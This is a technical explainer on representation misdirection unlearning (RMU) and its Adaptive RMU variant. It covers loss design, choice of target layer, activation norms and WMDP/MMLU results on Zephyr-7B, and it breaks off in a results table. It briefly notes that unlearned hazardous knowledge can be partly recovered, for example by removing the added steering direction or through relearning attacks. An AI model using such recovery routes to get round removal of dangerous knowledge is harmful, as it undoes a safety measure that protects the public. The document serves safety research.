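# Adaptive steering coefficients and layer choice in representation misdirection unlearning

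## How representation misdirection works and which settings it leaves open

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is meant to remove a language model's knowledge of a chosen subject, such as the engineering of dangerous viruses, while leaving its other knowledge in place. It is a form of machine unlearning, which seeks cheaper ways to remove knowledge than training a new model from scratch without the unwanted texts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with a set of exam questions that measure hazardous knowledge. The intended user was a company that runs a model on its own servers and wants it to lack dangerous knowledge even when someone gets past its refusals. RMU is still one of the most widely used unlearning methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), and researchers have built a family of variants on it.

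RMU changes the activations inside the network, whereas many other unlearning methods train the model to give unwanted text a lower probability.

### Activations, layers and norms

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Zephyr-7B, the open seven-billion-weight model usually used to test RMU, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Zephyr-7B, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the incoming vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

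For each token, a layer outputs a vector called its activation, which papers also call a hidden state or a representation. Each later layer gets information about the text only through the activations of the layer below it, so a change at a single layer can affect everything the model writes.

An activation has a direction and a length. The length, or activation norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it varies a great deal, both from layer to layer and from token to token. *Compared to What?* (2026) gives figures for GPT-2, a small model from 2019: in the middle of the network the first token of a text has a norm of about 3,000, and the other tokens have norms of about 87. (The first token is an "attention sink", a position that receives attention by default, whatever the text is about.)

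### The forget set and the retain set

RMU needs two collections of text. One of them, the forget set, contains the knowledge that the model should lose. For biology, Li and colleagues used the PubMed papers from which they had generated exam questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for keywords from offensive hacking and kept only the passages that another language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for such content. They did not train on the exam questions because they wanted a method that removes a whole area of knowledge from a limited sample of it. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

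The retain set contains text on which the model should not change. The standard choice is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also gathered ordinary biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set, since training on closely related text risks reteaching the model what it has just unlearned. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the WMDP texts, Wikitext and Zephyr-7B.

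### The loss

Training starts with two identical copies of the model. One stays frozen. The other changes, step by step, so as to reduce this quantity:

L = E‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α·E‖h(x_R) − h_frozen(x_R)‖²

Here x_F is a text from the forget set and x_R is a text from the retain set. The activation h(x) comes from the model being trained, at one chosen layer called the target layer, and h_frozen(x) comes from the frozen copy at the same layer. E is the average over texts, and ‖·‖² is the squared length. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, chosen once before training and then kept fixed. The steering coefficient c scales u to give the random target c·u, a fixed vector of length c.

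The left-hand term, the forget loss, reaches zero only if every text in the forget set produces the vector c·u at the target layer. Because all texts on a subject share the same target, later layers could not distinguish one question about viruses from another if the loss reached zero. In practice it does not, and researchers have since recovered part of the lost knowledge.

The right-hand term, the retain loss, is zero at the start because the two copies agree, so the forget loss alone determines the first update. The retain weight α sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. With the usual values, c = 6.5 and α = 1200, shifting the activations on ordinary text by just 0.19 adds as much to the total loss as leaving a forget-set activation 6.5 away from its target. This heavy penalty on side effects helps explain how such a crude method can leave general ability mostly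 intact.

Papers define h(x) differently. Li and colleagues measure the squared distance to the target for each token and then average. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024), whose notation the formula above follows, defines h(x) as the average of the activations of all tokens in the text. The token-by-token loss equals the squared distance between this average and the target, plus the spread of the token activations around their average, so it also pushes the activations together. Under the averaged version, taken literally, the average could sit exactly on the target while the individual activations lay scattered around it. The theoretical analysis by Dang and colleagues assumes that each token's activation ends up close to c·u, which the token-by-token loss enforces.

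The direction u is chosen at random, without regard to the content of the text, but not every direction is equally likely. The program draws each entry uniformly from the interval [0,1) and then rescales the vector to length 1. No entry can be negative, so u always lies in the all-positive part of the space, which is a tiny fraction of the whole in 4,096 dimensions. Such a vector makes an angle of about 30 degrees with the diagonal (the vector whose entries are all equal), and two separate draws are only about 41 degrees apart. Two directions drawn uniformly from the whole space would be almost perpendicular.

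The steering vector's direction seems to matter less than its length. Li and colleagues first released a method called CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text toward those of a supposed novice in the subject. They then found that CUT worked by making the activations longer, and that a random vector of the same length did just as well. RMU simplifies CUT by using a random vector. Their explanation is that later layers cannot easily process activations of unusual length. In Yi-34B, a larger model, activation norms on forget-set text rose sharply after around 200 training steps, while those on ordinary biology and computing texts stayed close to the original. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a research note on the published Zephyr-7B model, also found that the activation norm jumps at the target layer on hazardous prompts, and that the model answers them with stray words and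 blank lines.

### Standard settings and reference scores

On Zephyr-7B the standard settings are c = 6.5, α = 1200 and target layer 7, meaning the output vector of layer 7, which layer 8 receives. Training changes weights only in the target layer and the two before it (layers 5, 6 and 7). Li and colleagues found this sufficient, and it saves memory. Within those layers they trained only the MLPs, on the view that these store knowledge. Dang and colleagues ran 500 training steps with four texts at a time. To remove biology and cybersecurity together, the program alternates between them after each update.

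Li and colleagues chose the target layer by trying every layer from the third to the last, and they tried 150, 300 and 500 steps. They also tuned the retain weight and set the coefficient separately for each model. The table gives their settings for three models, with the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU.

| Model | Target layer | c | α | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
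| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B have the same target layer, but the steering coefficient for Mixtral-8x7B is 46 times as large, a difference that can't be predicted from the loss.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test released with RMU. It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They cover knowledge close to sensitive material but exclude the sensitive material itself. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an older test in the same format, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects and serves as a proxy for general knowledge. On both tests, the evaluator takes the letter (A, B, C or D) that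 the model scores highest as its answer. Successful unlearning lowers accuracy on WMDP without changing accuracy on MMLU.

The run by Dang and colleagues with the standard settings on Zephyr-7B is the most useful baseline for comparing the variants. WMDP biology fell from 63.7 to 28.8, WMDP cyber from 43.5 to 28.8, and MMLU from 58.1 to 56.8. Earlier unlearning methods did much worse in tests by Li and colleagues. The best of them on biology was SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forget set. It lowered the biology score only to 43.8 and lost about seven points on MMLU.

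The two RMU runs on Zephyr-7B used the same coefficient, retain weight and target layer, but their biology scores differ by 2.4 points. A gain of two or three points over a published RMU score is therefore not enough on its own to show that a variant is better than RMU.

A model that guesses among four options scores 25% on average, and a lower score is no better. On the 1,273 biology questions, guessing gives a score between about 22.6% and 27.4% 95% of the time, so the reference score of 28.8% is slightly above chance. To score far below 25%, a model must either recognise right answers and avoid them, or keep choosing a letter that is right less often. A method that reaches 23% has therefore not caused more forgetting than one that reaches 26%.

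The MMLU average can also hide damage to subjects close to the forgotten one. In Li and colleagues' Zephyr-7B run, the average fell by one point, but virology fell from 52.4 to 25.9, about the level of guessing, and computer security fell from 65.0 to 45.0. College biology lost only about five points, and the WMDP chemistry score, which the training did not target, stayed at 45.8. So RMU is selective, but it removes harmless virology knowledge along with the hazardous kind.

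These models all date from 2023, and the newest model Dang and colleagues tested, Llama-3-8B, dates from 2024. They are all small and old by the standards of late 2026. The scores are useful for comparing versions of RMU, but they are weak evidence about how any version would perform on a current frontier model.

### What the variants change

The most obvious setting to change is the length of the target. RMU uses the same length c for every text, regardless of the norm of the model's original activations, and with c = 6.5 the method stops working when the target layer is deeper in the network. Adaptive RMU, which Dang and colleagues proposed in the same paper, replaces c with β·‖h_frozen(x_F)‖, the original activation norm on that text times a scaling factor β. With β = 5, the target is five times as long as the original activation.

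Choosing a layer involves deciding where to compute the loss, which layers to train, and which weights to train within them. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes all of these independently, along with the coefficient. The choice of tokens in the loss can also decide the outcome, as *Compared to What?* found on GPT-2. With the target at block 6 (a block is a layer) and every token included, the first token dominated the loss. Its norm was 3,000, against 87 for other tokens, which made its squared length more than a thousand times as large, and nearly all of the training went into moving that one vector. The model still answered every forget-set question correctly, while its general text prediction got worse. Leaving out the first token fixed that imbalance, but accuracy only fell to 99%, because the forget and retain prompts shared the same sentence templates and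 the two loss terms pulled the representations of the same words in opposite directions. Moving to block 9 and counting only the last word of the prompt and the answer still did not produce enough forgetting on GPT-2. The same method succeeded on a Qwen3 model, at block 21 of 28, after 1,000 steps.

Other variants of misdirection change the target or the loss. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that adds a random vector to the original activation, h_frozen(x_F) + c·ε, so that each text's activation moves a fixed distance from its own starting point rather than toward a shared one. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) replaces the random direction with a vector of +1s and −1s, with weights for the features that matter most. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*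 (2026) keeps the target but removes the activation's main directions of variation before measuring the distance between them. This leaves only the minor directions, where changes should be harder to reverse. RMU-LAT, a baseline in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), combines the original RMU loss with latent adversarial training, in which the model is trained to meet its objective while an adversary disturbs its activations.

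## Why a fixed coefficient stops working at deeper layers

With c = 6.5, RMU works on Zephyr-7B only if the target layer is in the first third of the network. Dang and colleagues repeated the training with each target layer from 3 to 31, keeping the coefficient, retain weight and number of steps the same. They describe RMU as effective at layers 3 to 10 and ineffective from layer 11 on.

The scores for individual layers are less consistent. WMDP biology falls from 63.7 to 28.8 with the target at layer 7, but only to 50.9 at layer 10 and to 62.7 at layer 11. The drop at layer 10, the last of the "effective" layers, is therefore almost two thirds smaller than at layer 7. The results are uneven at the earliest layers too, with the cybersecurity score hardly falling at layers 3 and 4.

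Dang and colleagues also tracked the activation norm on forget-set text during training. The forget loss converged only in the early layers, where the norm started below 6.5 and rose towards it. In the middle and later layers, the norm started above 6.5 and barely moved. They concluded that RMU needs a coefficient larger than the original norm, which is why Adaptive RMU scales its target by that norm.

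### Why activations get longer with depth

The parts of a layer only add to the incoming vector, so whatever one part adds stays there unless a later part adds its opposite. Each part reads a normalised copy of the vector, which has been rescaled to a standard length. Exact cancellation is hard because this copy no longer shows the original size of what needs to be cancelled. A network can more easily outweigh old information by making each new addition a little larger.

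In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. The norm tends to grow with depth in other models too, but in some it falls over part of the network, and the first token's norm follows a different curve. Norms also differ between models at the same depth, which may be why Li and colleagues needed a much larger coefficient for Mixtral-8x7B than for Zephyr-7B at the same layer.

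Normalisation also limits the effect of length alone. If an activation doubles in length but keeps its direction, the next part of the network receives the same rescaled activation. Length matters when one component is much longer than the rest, because rescaling then leaves little of the others.

### A worked example

Suppose that the original activation h is at right angles to the random direction u. This is roughly what one would expect if the entries of h average out near zero. The squared distance from h to the target is then

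‖h − c·u‖² = ‖h‖² + c²

The first term comes from the old activation, which the model would have to remove, and the second from the target, which it would have to add. With c = 6.5, the second term is 42.25 at every layer. The norms in the table are illustrations, not measurements from Zephyr-7B.

| Original norm | Starting loss | Share due to the old activation | Change of direction if the model adds all of c·u |
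| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 46.25 | 9% | 73° |
| 6.5 | 84.5 | 50% | 45° |
| 40 | 1,642.25 | 97% | 9° |

When the activation h has norm 2, adding 6.5·u without otherwise changing it removes 91% of the loss. The sum points mostly along u, so the later layers receive little else. At norm 40, the same addition removes less than 3% of the loss and turns the activation by only 9 degrees, so the later layers still receive almost everything they did before.

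To remove the other 97%, the model would have to shrink the old activation, which does little to make it forget. If an activation's length falls from 40 to 20 and its direction stays the same, the next part of the network processes it the same way, although whatever the later layers add will then have more weight. At a deep layer, most of the possible reduction in the loss therefore comes from a change that would leave much of the knowledge readable. Li and colleagues attribute RMU's effect to the opposite change, lengthening the activation.

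The 97% figure somewhat overstates the imbalance because old activations differ from token to token. A weight change that shrinks one may lengthen another, while the push towards u is the same for every token.

### Is the norm the cause?

Nothing special happens to the loss when the activation norm passes c, which is 6.5 in the table and marks where the two terms are equal. The gradient (the direction and strength of the push on the activation) has a length of twice the distance to the target, so the push on an activation of norm 40 is six times as strong as on one of norm 2. This does not make the steps much bigger, because AdamW, the optimiser that Dang and colleagues used, largely evens out the scale of the gradients. Depth mainly changes the direction of the push, which at norm 40 points almost entirely towards a shorter activation.

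The layer-by-layer scores also fit badly with a threshold, because a norm below c is not sufficient for forgetting. At layer 10, norms start below 6.5, yet RMU has lost most of its effect on biology. Layers 3 and 4 should be the easiest cases, but cybersecurity knowledge survives at both. Perhaps activations so early in the network don't yet distinguish hacking material from ordinary code well enough for the model to treat the two differently.

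There is better evidence that the length of the target relative to the activation matters. Dang and colleagues found that, with the target layer held at 7, a larger c made WMDP accuracy fall faster and further but also lowered MMLU accuracy. Depth can't explain this, since the layer was fixed. Scaling the target to the original activation norm also restores forgetting at many of the deeper layers, with the same retain weight and the same number of trained layers. So the ratio of c to the norm affects forgetting, and a norm above c is a rough sign that the ratio is too low.

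The exact layer at which the norm passes 6.5 also depends on how one measures it. Dang and colleagues average over tokens, which lowers the measured norm when the token vectors point in different directions. A first token with a very large norm would raise it.

The flat norm curves at deep layers do not show whether training failed to add the random vector u or added it in full with hardly any effect. In slides for their conference talk, Dang and colleagues say that a small c leaves later layers unable to reach the target, so unlearning fails. That is true of the target as a whole. But if a model with an original norm of 40 learned to add all of 6.5·u, its norm would rise only to 40.5, which would look like no change on most plots. Measuring the angle between the activation and u at a deep layer would distinguish the two cases, but the paper's angle measurements are for layer 7.

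The norm does not fall either, even though shrinking it could remove most of the loss. This has two plausible explanations, neither specific to c.

One reason a fixed coefficient stops working at deeper layers is that RMU trains only three layers. The output of layer 20 is the sum of the token's initial vector and 42 later additions, two from each of 21 layers. Training directly changes only three of those additions, the MLP outputs of layers 18, 19 and 20. To shrink the activation, these three MLPs would have to add the negative of what all the other parts added, which differs for every token. With the target at layer 7, there are only 16 additions, and the model hardly needs to cancel any of them because adding one fixed vector is enough.

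The published Zephyr-7B model was restricted even further. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, the training changed only the weights that determine what each MLP neuron writes, not those that determine when it fires. A neuron that already fires on virology text can easily learn to write u instead of its usual output, but it is much harder to build a negative copy of an arbitrary activation this way. On a handful of hazardous prompts, the model's activations diverged dramatically from the original's only from the output of layer 7 onwards, although layers 5 and 6 had also been trained. That looks like a late addition rather than a gradual rewriting of the earlier layers' output.

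The other possible reason is the retain penalty. Suppose any change in the model on forget-set text also appears on ordinary text at a fraction p of its strength. The total loss is then lowest at 1/(1 + αp²) of the full change. With α = 1200, that share is 89% when p is 1%, about half when p is 3%, and 8% when p is 10%.

That expression includes neither the norm nor the depth, so the penalty does not by itself favour early layers. It could favour them indirectly if shrinking activations leaks into other text more than adding to them does, and it probably does. Earlier layers write a lot of information that is common to all text, such as grammar and position, and neurons that cancelled it in a virology paper would tend to cancel it in a Wikipedia article too. With a 10% leak, a norm of 40 would fall only to about 37, so it would again look nearly flat.

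Keeping c = 6.5 at a deep layer while training every layer up to it would help to separate these explanations, as would doing the same with a much smaller retain weight. Dang and colleagues list the restriction to three layers as a limitation because it may hide other ways the model could generalise. Neither the three-layer restriction nor the retain weight can be the whole explanation, though, because a longer target succeeds at many of these layers with both unchanged.

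### The attempt to derive the best coefficient

Dang and colleagues also approached the problem mathematically. Their argument uses noise sensitivity, which measures how much the output of later layers changes when noise disturbs an activation. Let ĥ be the average activation on the forget set, and let g be the stretch of the network from the target layer to some later layer. For a noise vector ξ, the sensitivity is

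Φ = ‖g(ĥ + ξ) − g(ĥ)‖² / ‖g(ĥ)‖²

Successful RMU training replaces ĥ with c·u + ε, where ε is a small remaining error. This is equivalent to adding the noise ξ = c·u + ε − ĥ to ĥ. Dang and colleagues define unlearning as minimizing Φ for this noise.

The function g is too complicated to handle directly, so they replace it with a linear approximation. The approximation uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that records how much each entry of the output changes with each entry of the input. Since the denominator of Φ does not depend on c, they are left with

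‖J(c·u + ε − ĥ)‖²

This is a quadratic in c. Setting its derivative to zero gives

c = ‖J(ĥ − ε)‖ / ‖Ju‖ × cos(Ju, J(ĥ − ε))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The algebra is right, but Φ is the wrong quantity to minimise. A small Φ means that the later layers produce nearly the same output as before, so the model has forgotten almost nothing. The formula gives the multiple of u that least disturbs the original computation.

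For example, if the later layers pass their input through unchanged, J is the identity matrix, and the formula without ε becomes c = ‖ĥ‖·cos(u, ĥ). The "best" coefficient is then zero when u is at right angles to the average activation ĥ, and ‖ĥ‖ when u points in the same direction as ĥ, which makes the target the original activation itself. So c can never be larger than the original norm. Yet Dang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that c should be larger than the norm, and those experiments are the better guide.

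Reversing the objective doesn't fix the derivation. As long as Ju is not zero, the quadratic grows without limit as c increases, so maximising it would mean making c as large as possible. Any sensible upper limit has to come from the damage to other abilities, which the derivation leaves out. The linear approximation is also doubtful, because it holds only for small changes around ĥ. In the example with norm 2, RMU moves the activation by 6.8, more than three times that norm.

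Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation does not directly show which coefficient suits which layer. To find out, they added a fixed noise vector to the average forget-set activation and compared the sensitivity of different layers. In the original Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, deeper layers were less sensitive. They inferred that early layers need a smaller c and later layers a larger one. The slides present the claim about later layers as a question, to be tested by the runs at different target layers.

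The inference is consistent with the argument about norms but supports it less than it seems to, because Φ divides by the squared length of the layer's output. If outputs get longer with depth, the same noise will tend to give a lower Φ at a deeper layer, whether or not that layer handles noise any better. The experiment may therefore be measuring the growth of the norm again rather than providing separate evidence.

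After RMU at layer 7, sensitivity to noise was lowest at layer 8. This could be because RMU lengthens the activation that layer 8 receives, and a fixed amount of noise is a smaller fraction of a longer vector. Dang and colleagues, though, take the result as support for their definition of unlearning.

### What a larger coefficient does to the activations and the output

The measurements of c's effect at layer 7 don't depend on the derivation. Dang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with c = 1, 2, 5 and 10, and computed the cosine between u and the activation for every text in the biology and cybersecurity forget sets. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosines rose with c, and at c = 5 and c = 10 they peaked close to 1.

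They present this as confirmation of the formula, in which c and a cosine rise together, but the experiment measured a different cosine, computed from the trained model's activations. The formula's cosine compares u with the model's average activation before training, after both have passed through J. Those vectors are fixed before training, so the choice of c can't change the angle between them.

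A simpler calculation gives the same pattern without relying on noise sensitivity or assuming any loss of the original content. Adding c·u to an activation of norm 2 that is orthogonal to u gives a vector whose cosine with u is c/√(c² + 4), which is 0.45, 0.71, 0.93 and 0.98 for the four coefficients.

High alignment is therefore weak evidence of erasure. The cosine can be 0.98 even if the activation still contains everything it did before, as long as the random vector added to it is much longer. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* supports this reading. It reports that removing the added direction from the published RMU model made the activations much more like the original ones, and the model wrote coherent text on hazardous topics again.

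The coefficient also affects how strongly the model favours the tokens it writes. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Dang and colleagues had the original model and the RMU models write 30 tokens in response to each of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, and recorded the highest logit at every step. These values were spread widely in the original model, but in the RMU models they were generally lower and clustered in a roughly bell-shaped curve. They fell further as the coefficient c increased.

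The theoretical explanation of this result is again weaker than the result itself. If every forget-set activation equals c·u plus a small, normally distributed error, it follows that the logits are also normally distributed, to a first approximation, around the values that c·u alone would produce. Dang and colleagues also suggest that a larger c could make the logits more random, because the variance of c·u grows with c². But u is fixed, so c·u is a constant and can't cause any variation between questions. The variation has to come from the error term, and normalisation should make a given error matter less when the whole activation vector is longer.

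The later layers' highest logits are similar from one question to the next, as expected if those layers receive nearly the same vector for every question. Growing randomness would explain this similarity less well.

A fall in the highest logit does not necessarily mean the model is less confident, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. Subtracting the same amount from every logit would lower the maximum but leave the probabilities unchanged. The probability of the chosen token, or its lead over the runner-up, would be a more direct measure of confidence.

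## Scaling the random target by the original activation norm

Adaptive RMU replaces RMU's fixed length c with a multiple of the activation norm that the model had before training. For a forget-set text x_F, the target is β·‖h_frozen(x_F)‖·u, and training reduces

L = E‖h(x_F) − β·‖h_frozen(x_F)‖·u‖² + α·E‖h(x_R) − h_frozen(x_R)‖²

The retain loss is the same as in RMU, and u is still a random unit vector drawn once. Only the target's length differs. With β = 5, the target has length 10 for a text whose original activation has norm 2, and length 200 for a text whose original activation has norm 40.

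Dang and colleagues tried β = 2, 3, 5 and 10, although their formula for the best coefficient implies a β of at most 1 in the simplest case.

### The algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw the random unit vector u.
2. Take a batch of forget-set texts and a batch of retain-set texts.
3. Run both batches through the trained model and the frozen copy, and record the activations at the target layer.
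4. Compute the frozen copy's activation norm on the forget-set texts and multiply it by β to get the length of the target.
5. Compute the loss and update the weights of the three trained layers. Then return to step 2, until 500 updates are complete.

The norm has to come from the frozen copy of the model. If it came from the model in training and gradients flowed through it, the model could bring the loss to zero by shrinking its activations to zero. If gradients did not flow through it, the target would grow with the activation and always stay five times as long.

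The target differs between texts, but for a given text it stays the same throughout unlearning because the frozen copy of the model never changes. In their conference slides, Dang and colleagues describe the method as adjusting c dynamically during unlearning, which is true only of the differences between texts.

They also claim that the method takes no more compute than RMU, because the program can compute the norm in the first iteration and cache it. In the master's thesis *Understanding the Effects of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang (2025) adds that it needs no extra forward pass (a run of a text through the model). This is right for the first batch, because the trained model is still identical to the frozen copy and its own activations supply the norm. But 500 steps with four texts each use 2,000 texts, and a norm from the first batch doesn't give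 the exact norms for the rest.

Giving each text its own norm requires the frozen copy to process every forget-set text at least once. RMU's loss doesn't require that pass, but the thesis's pseudocode for RMU includes it, which makes the two methods appear to use the same amount of compute. The extra compute is modest, since a step of RMU already takes three forward passes and the fourth requires no gradients. Reusing the first batch's norm throughout would add almost no compute, but the method would then be ordinary RMU with an automatically chosen c.

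### One norm per text or one per token

In the original notation, h(x) is the average of a text's token activations, so each text has one norm and one target length. The thesis uses h(x) for a matrix with one row per token. Dang can't mean the norm of the whole matrix, because for 512 tokens it would be about 23 times a typical token's norm, and β = 5 would then make the target more than 100 times as long as the activation it replaces.

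Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used Adaptive RMU in a competition to remove sensitive content from language models. Their formula gives each token its own target, β times that token's original activation norm.

The same β gives targets of different lengths in the two versions, because the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their average length. If the token activations in a long text all have the same norm and the cosine between any two is 0.25, their average is half as long as each activation. A target five times the norm of the average is then only 2.5 times as long as a token's activation.

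Scaling each token's target by its own activation norm also gives great weight to tokens with unusually long activations. In GPT-2, the first token's norm is about 35 times that of the others. With β = 5, per-token scaling would make the first token account for about 70% of the starting forget loss on a 512-token text. Its share would be about 8% if all tokens shared a target five times as long as their average norm. Moving that token is mostly wasted effort, so using one target length per text looks safer for models like GPT-2.

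It is also unclear which vector the norm describes. Dang writes that the activation comes from the MLP module. If this means the MLP's own output, before the layer adds it to the incoming vector, the norm is not that of the layer's full output. An MLP output of norm 5 would get a target of length 25, which is still shorter than a full output of norm 40. Comparing values of β therefore requires knowing which vector was used. The argument below uses the layer's full output.

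### What the scaling achieves

Suppose that every activation at a deep layer is s times as long as at an early layer, and that the layers are otherwise alike. Adaptive RMU then makes the target s times as long too, so moving an activation the same fraction of the way towards it takes a change s times as large. The forget loss and the retain loss both grow by a factor of s². Multiplying the whole loss by s² doesn't move its minimum, so a given α gives the same trade-off between forgetting and side effects at both layers.

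With a fixed c, the forget loss at the deep layer is

‖s·h − c·u‖² = s²·‖h − (c/s)·u‖²

If a deep layer's activations are s times as long as an early layer's, its forget loss with coefficient c is s² times the early layer's loss with coefficient c/s. For example, if the activations are 20 times as long, c = 6.5 at the deep layer is equivalent to c = 0.325 at the early one. The retain loss also grows by a factor of s², so the deep layer has the same relative penalty on side effects but a much weaker push to forget.

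For the same activation of norm 40 at right angles to u, setting β = 5 gives a target of length 200 and a starting loss of 40² + 200² = 41,600. The original activation contributes 1,600 of that loss, or about 4%, compared with 97% when c was 6.5. Adding 200·u to the activation removes the other 96% and turns it by 79 degrees instead of 9.

These proportions depend only on β. The old activation's share of the starting loss is 1/(1 + β²). The table gives the results for the four values of β that Dang and colleagues tried. Its last column shows the old activation's remaining strength after the next part of the network rescales the sum to a standard length.

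| β | Target length at norm 40 | Old activation's share of the loss | Change of direction | Old activation's remaining strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80 | 20% | 63° | 45% |
| 3 | 120 | 10% | 72° | 32% |
| 5 | 200 | 4% | 79° | 20% |
| 10 | 400 | 1% | 84° | 10% |

For comparison, c = 6.5 at a norm of 2 corresponds to β = 3.25.

With scaling, adding the random vector therefore lowers the forget loss substantially at any depth, but the model doesn't have to erase the old activation. With β = 5, a model that adds the vector and erases nothing can still remove 96% of the forget loss, and the later layers receive the old content at a fifth of its former strength.

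The side effects scale in the same way. If 1% of any change on forget-set text also appears on ordinary text with activations of the same norm, then with α = 1200 the loss is lowest when the ordinary activations move by about 2% of their norm for β = 2, 4.6% for β = 5 and 9% for β = 10. These percentages are the same at every layer. So β controls the same trade-off that c did, but in units that don't depend on the norm.

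### Where the argument is idealised

Real layers differ in more than the norm of their activations. In their later paper on random perturbations, Dang and colleagues write that deeper target layers need larger values of c "(or β)". If β also has to rise with depth, the norm accounts for only part of the difference between layers. The original paper's scores for individual layers all use β = 5, so we can't tell from them how the best β changes with depth.

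One reason to expect a change is that training still updates only three layers. Their MLPs take a normalised input, which doesn't get longer with depth, so producing a vector 20 times as long requires weight changes about 20 times as large. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the loss. At the learning rate of 0.00005 that Dang and colleagues used, 500 steps can move a weight by about 0.025. Training may therefore end before the activations in a deep layer reach a very long target.

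A deeper target layer also leaves fewer later layers to disrupt, and by that point the model has computed more of the answer. Scaling the random target doesn't change this, and the benefit of Adaptive RMU fades towards the end of the network.

Norms also differ between texts at the same layer, so Adaptive RMU gives each text a target with the same direction but a different length. To hit every target exactly, the trained MLPs would have to compute each text's original norm. Adding one fixed vector to the activations for all hazardous text is much easier, and the best length for that vector is β times the average norm. So in practice, Adaptive RMU may behave much like RMU with a single, larger c for each layer.

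An experiment could settle this by comparing Adaptive RMU with ordinary RMU whose c is five times the average norm at each layer. The comparison Dang and colleagues call an ablation test instead holds c at 6.5 for every layer. It shows that a longer target helps in deeper layers, but it can't separate that benefit from the benefit of setting the target's length for each text.

### Does Adaptive RMU make tuning cheaper?

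Dang and colleagues claim that Adaptive RMU reduces tuning by a factor of L, the number of layers. They argue that RMU needs a grid search over both c and the target layer, with a separate training run for every combination. Adaptive RMU needs a search over only β for a given layer.

But for a given layer, RMU only needs a search over c. The factor of L comes from comparing a search across all layers with a search at one layer. If both methods search layers 3 to 31 and try four coefficient values at each, both need 116 runs.

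Adaptive RMU can save runs if the best β at one layer also suits the others. One could then try four values of β at one layer and use the best one at the remaining 28. This would take 32 runs, 3.6 times fewer than the 116 needed to try four lengths at each of the 29 layers. The saving would approach a factor of 29 only with a very large number of lengths to try at each layer. The paper's later remark about deeper layers also puts in doubt whether β carries over between layers.

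Dang and colleagues searched for the target layer from the third layer to the last, chose β from the four values by grid search, and reported results for β = 5. In the later paper, they used β = 3 for the same Zephyr-7B model, again at layer 7, so the choice of β isn't settled even for one layer of one model.

Dang and colleagues concede in the original paper that manual tuning of β leaves the problem "not fully resolved". On one slide, they write that the method still needs a grid search, though not over both the layer and c. But on the summary slide, they incorrectly claim that it "eliminates the need of hyperparameter tuning".

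Dosajh and Sanghi also call minimal tuning a key advantage of Adaptive RMU, but they still had to search for a layer. They tried all 14 sets of three consecutive layers in the 16-layer OLMo-1B, and their overall score ranged from 0.27 to 0.55 depending on the set.

A more defensible benefit is that β has a narrower plausible range than c. Li and colleagues used coefficients from 6.5 to 300 on different models. When Dang and colleagues tuned the variant that adds a random vector of fixed length to the original activation, they tried 11 lengths between 5 and 100 at a single layer. They had needed only four values of β, between 2 and 10. Users of ordinary RMU can get most of this benefit without extra training by measuring the average activation norm at the target layer on a few forget-set texts and setting c to a small multiple of that norm.

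Adaptive RMU still requires tuning the retain weight α. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, criticise both RMU and Adaptive RMU for keeping α fixed during training, because they found its best value varied substantially across models and datasets. One α would suit Adaptive RMU on every model if models differed only in the length of their activations. But the paper's own variant, which removes length from the loss by comparing only the directions of activations, still needed α to be adjusted automatically for each model.

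## Measured gains across layers and models

The main experiment compares RMU, with c fixed at 6.5, and Adaptive RMU, with β fixed at 5, on Zephyr-7B at every target layer from 3 to 31. Both use the biology and cybersecurity forget sets, with Wikitext as the retain set. Dang and colleagues then tested Adaptive RMU alone on three more models and on three ordinary exam subjects.

### Layer 7 of Zephyr-7B

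Their headline comparison uses layer 7, the standard target layer for RMU on this model.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
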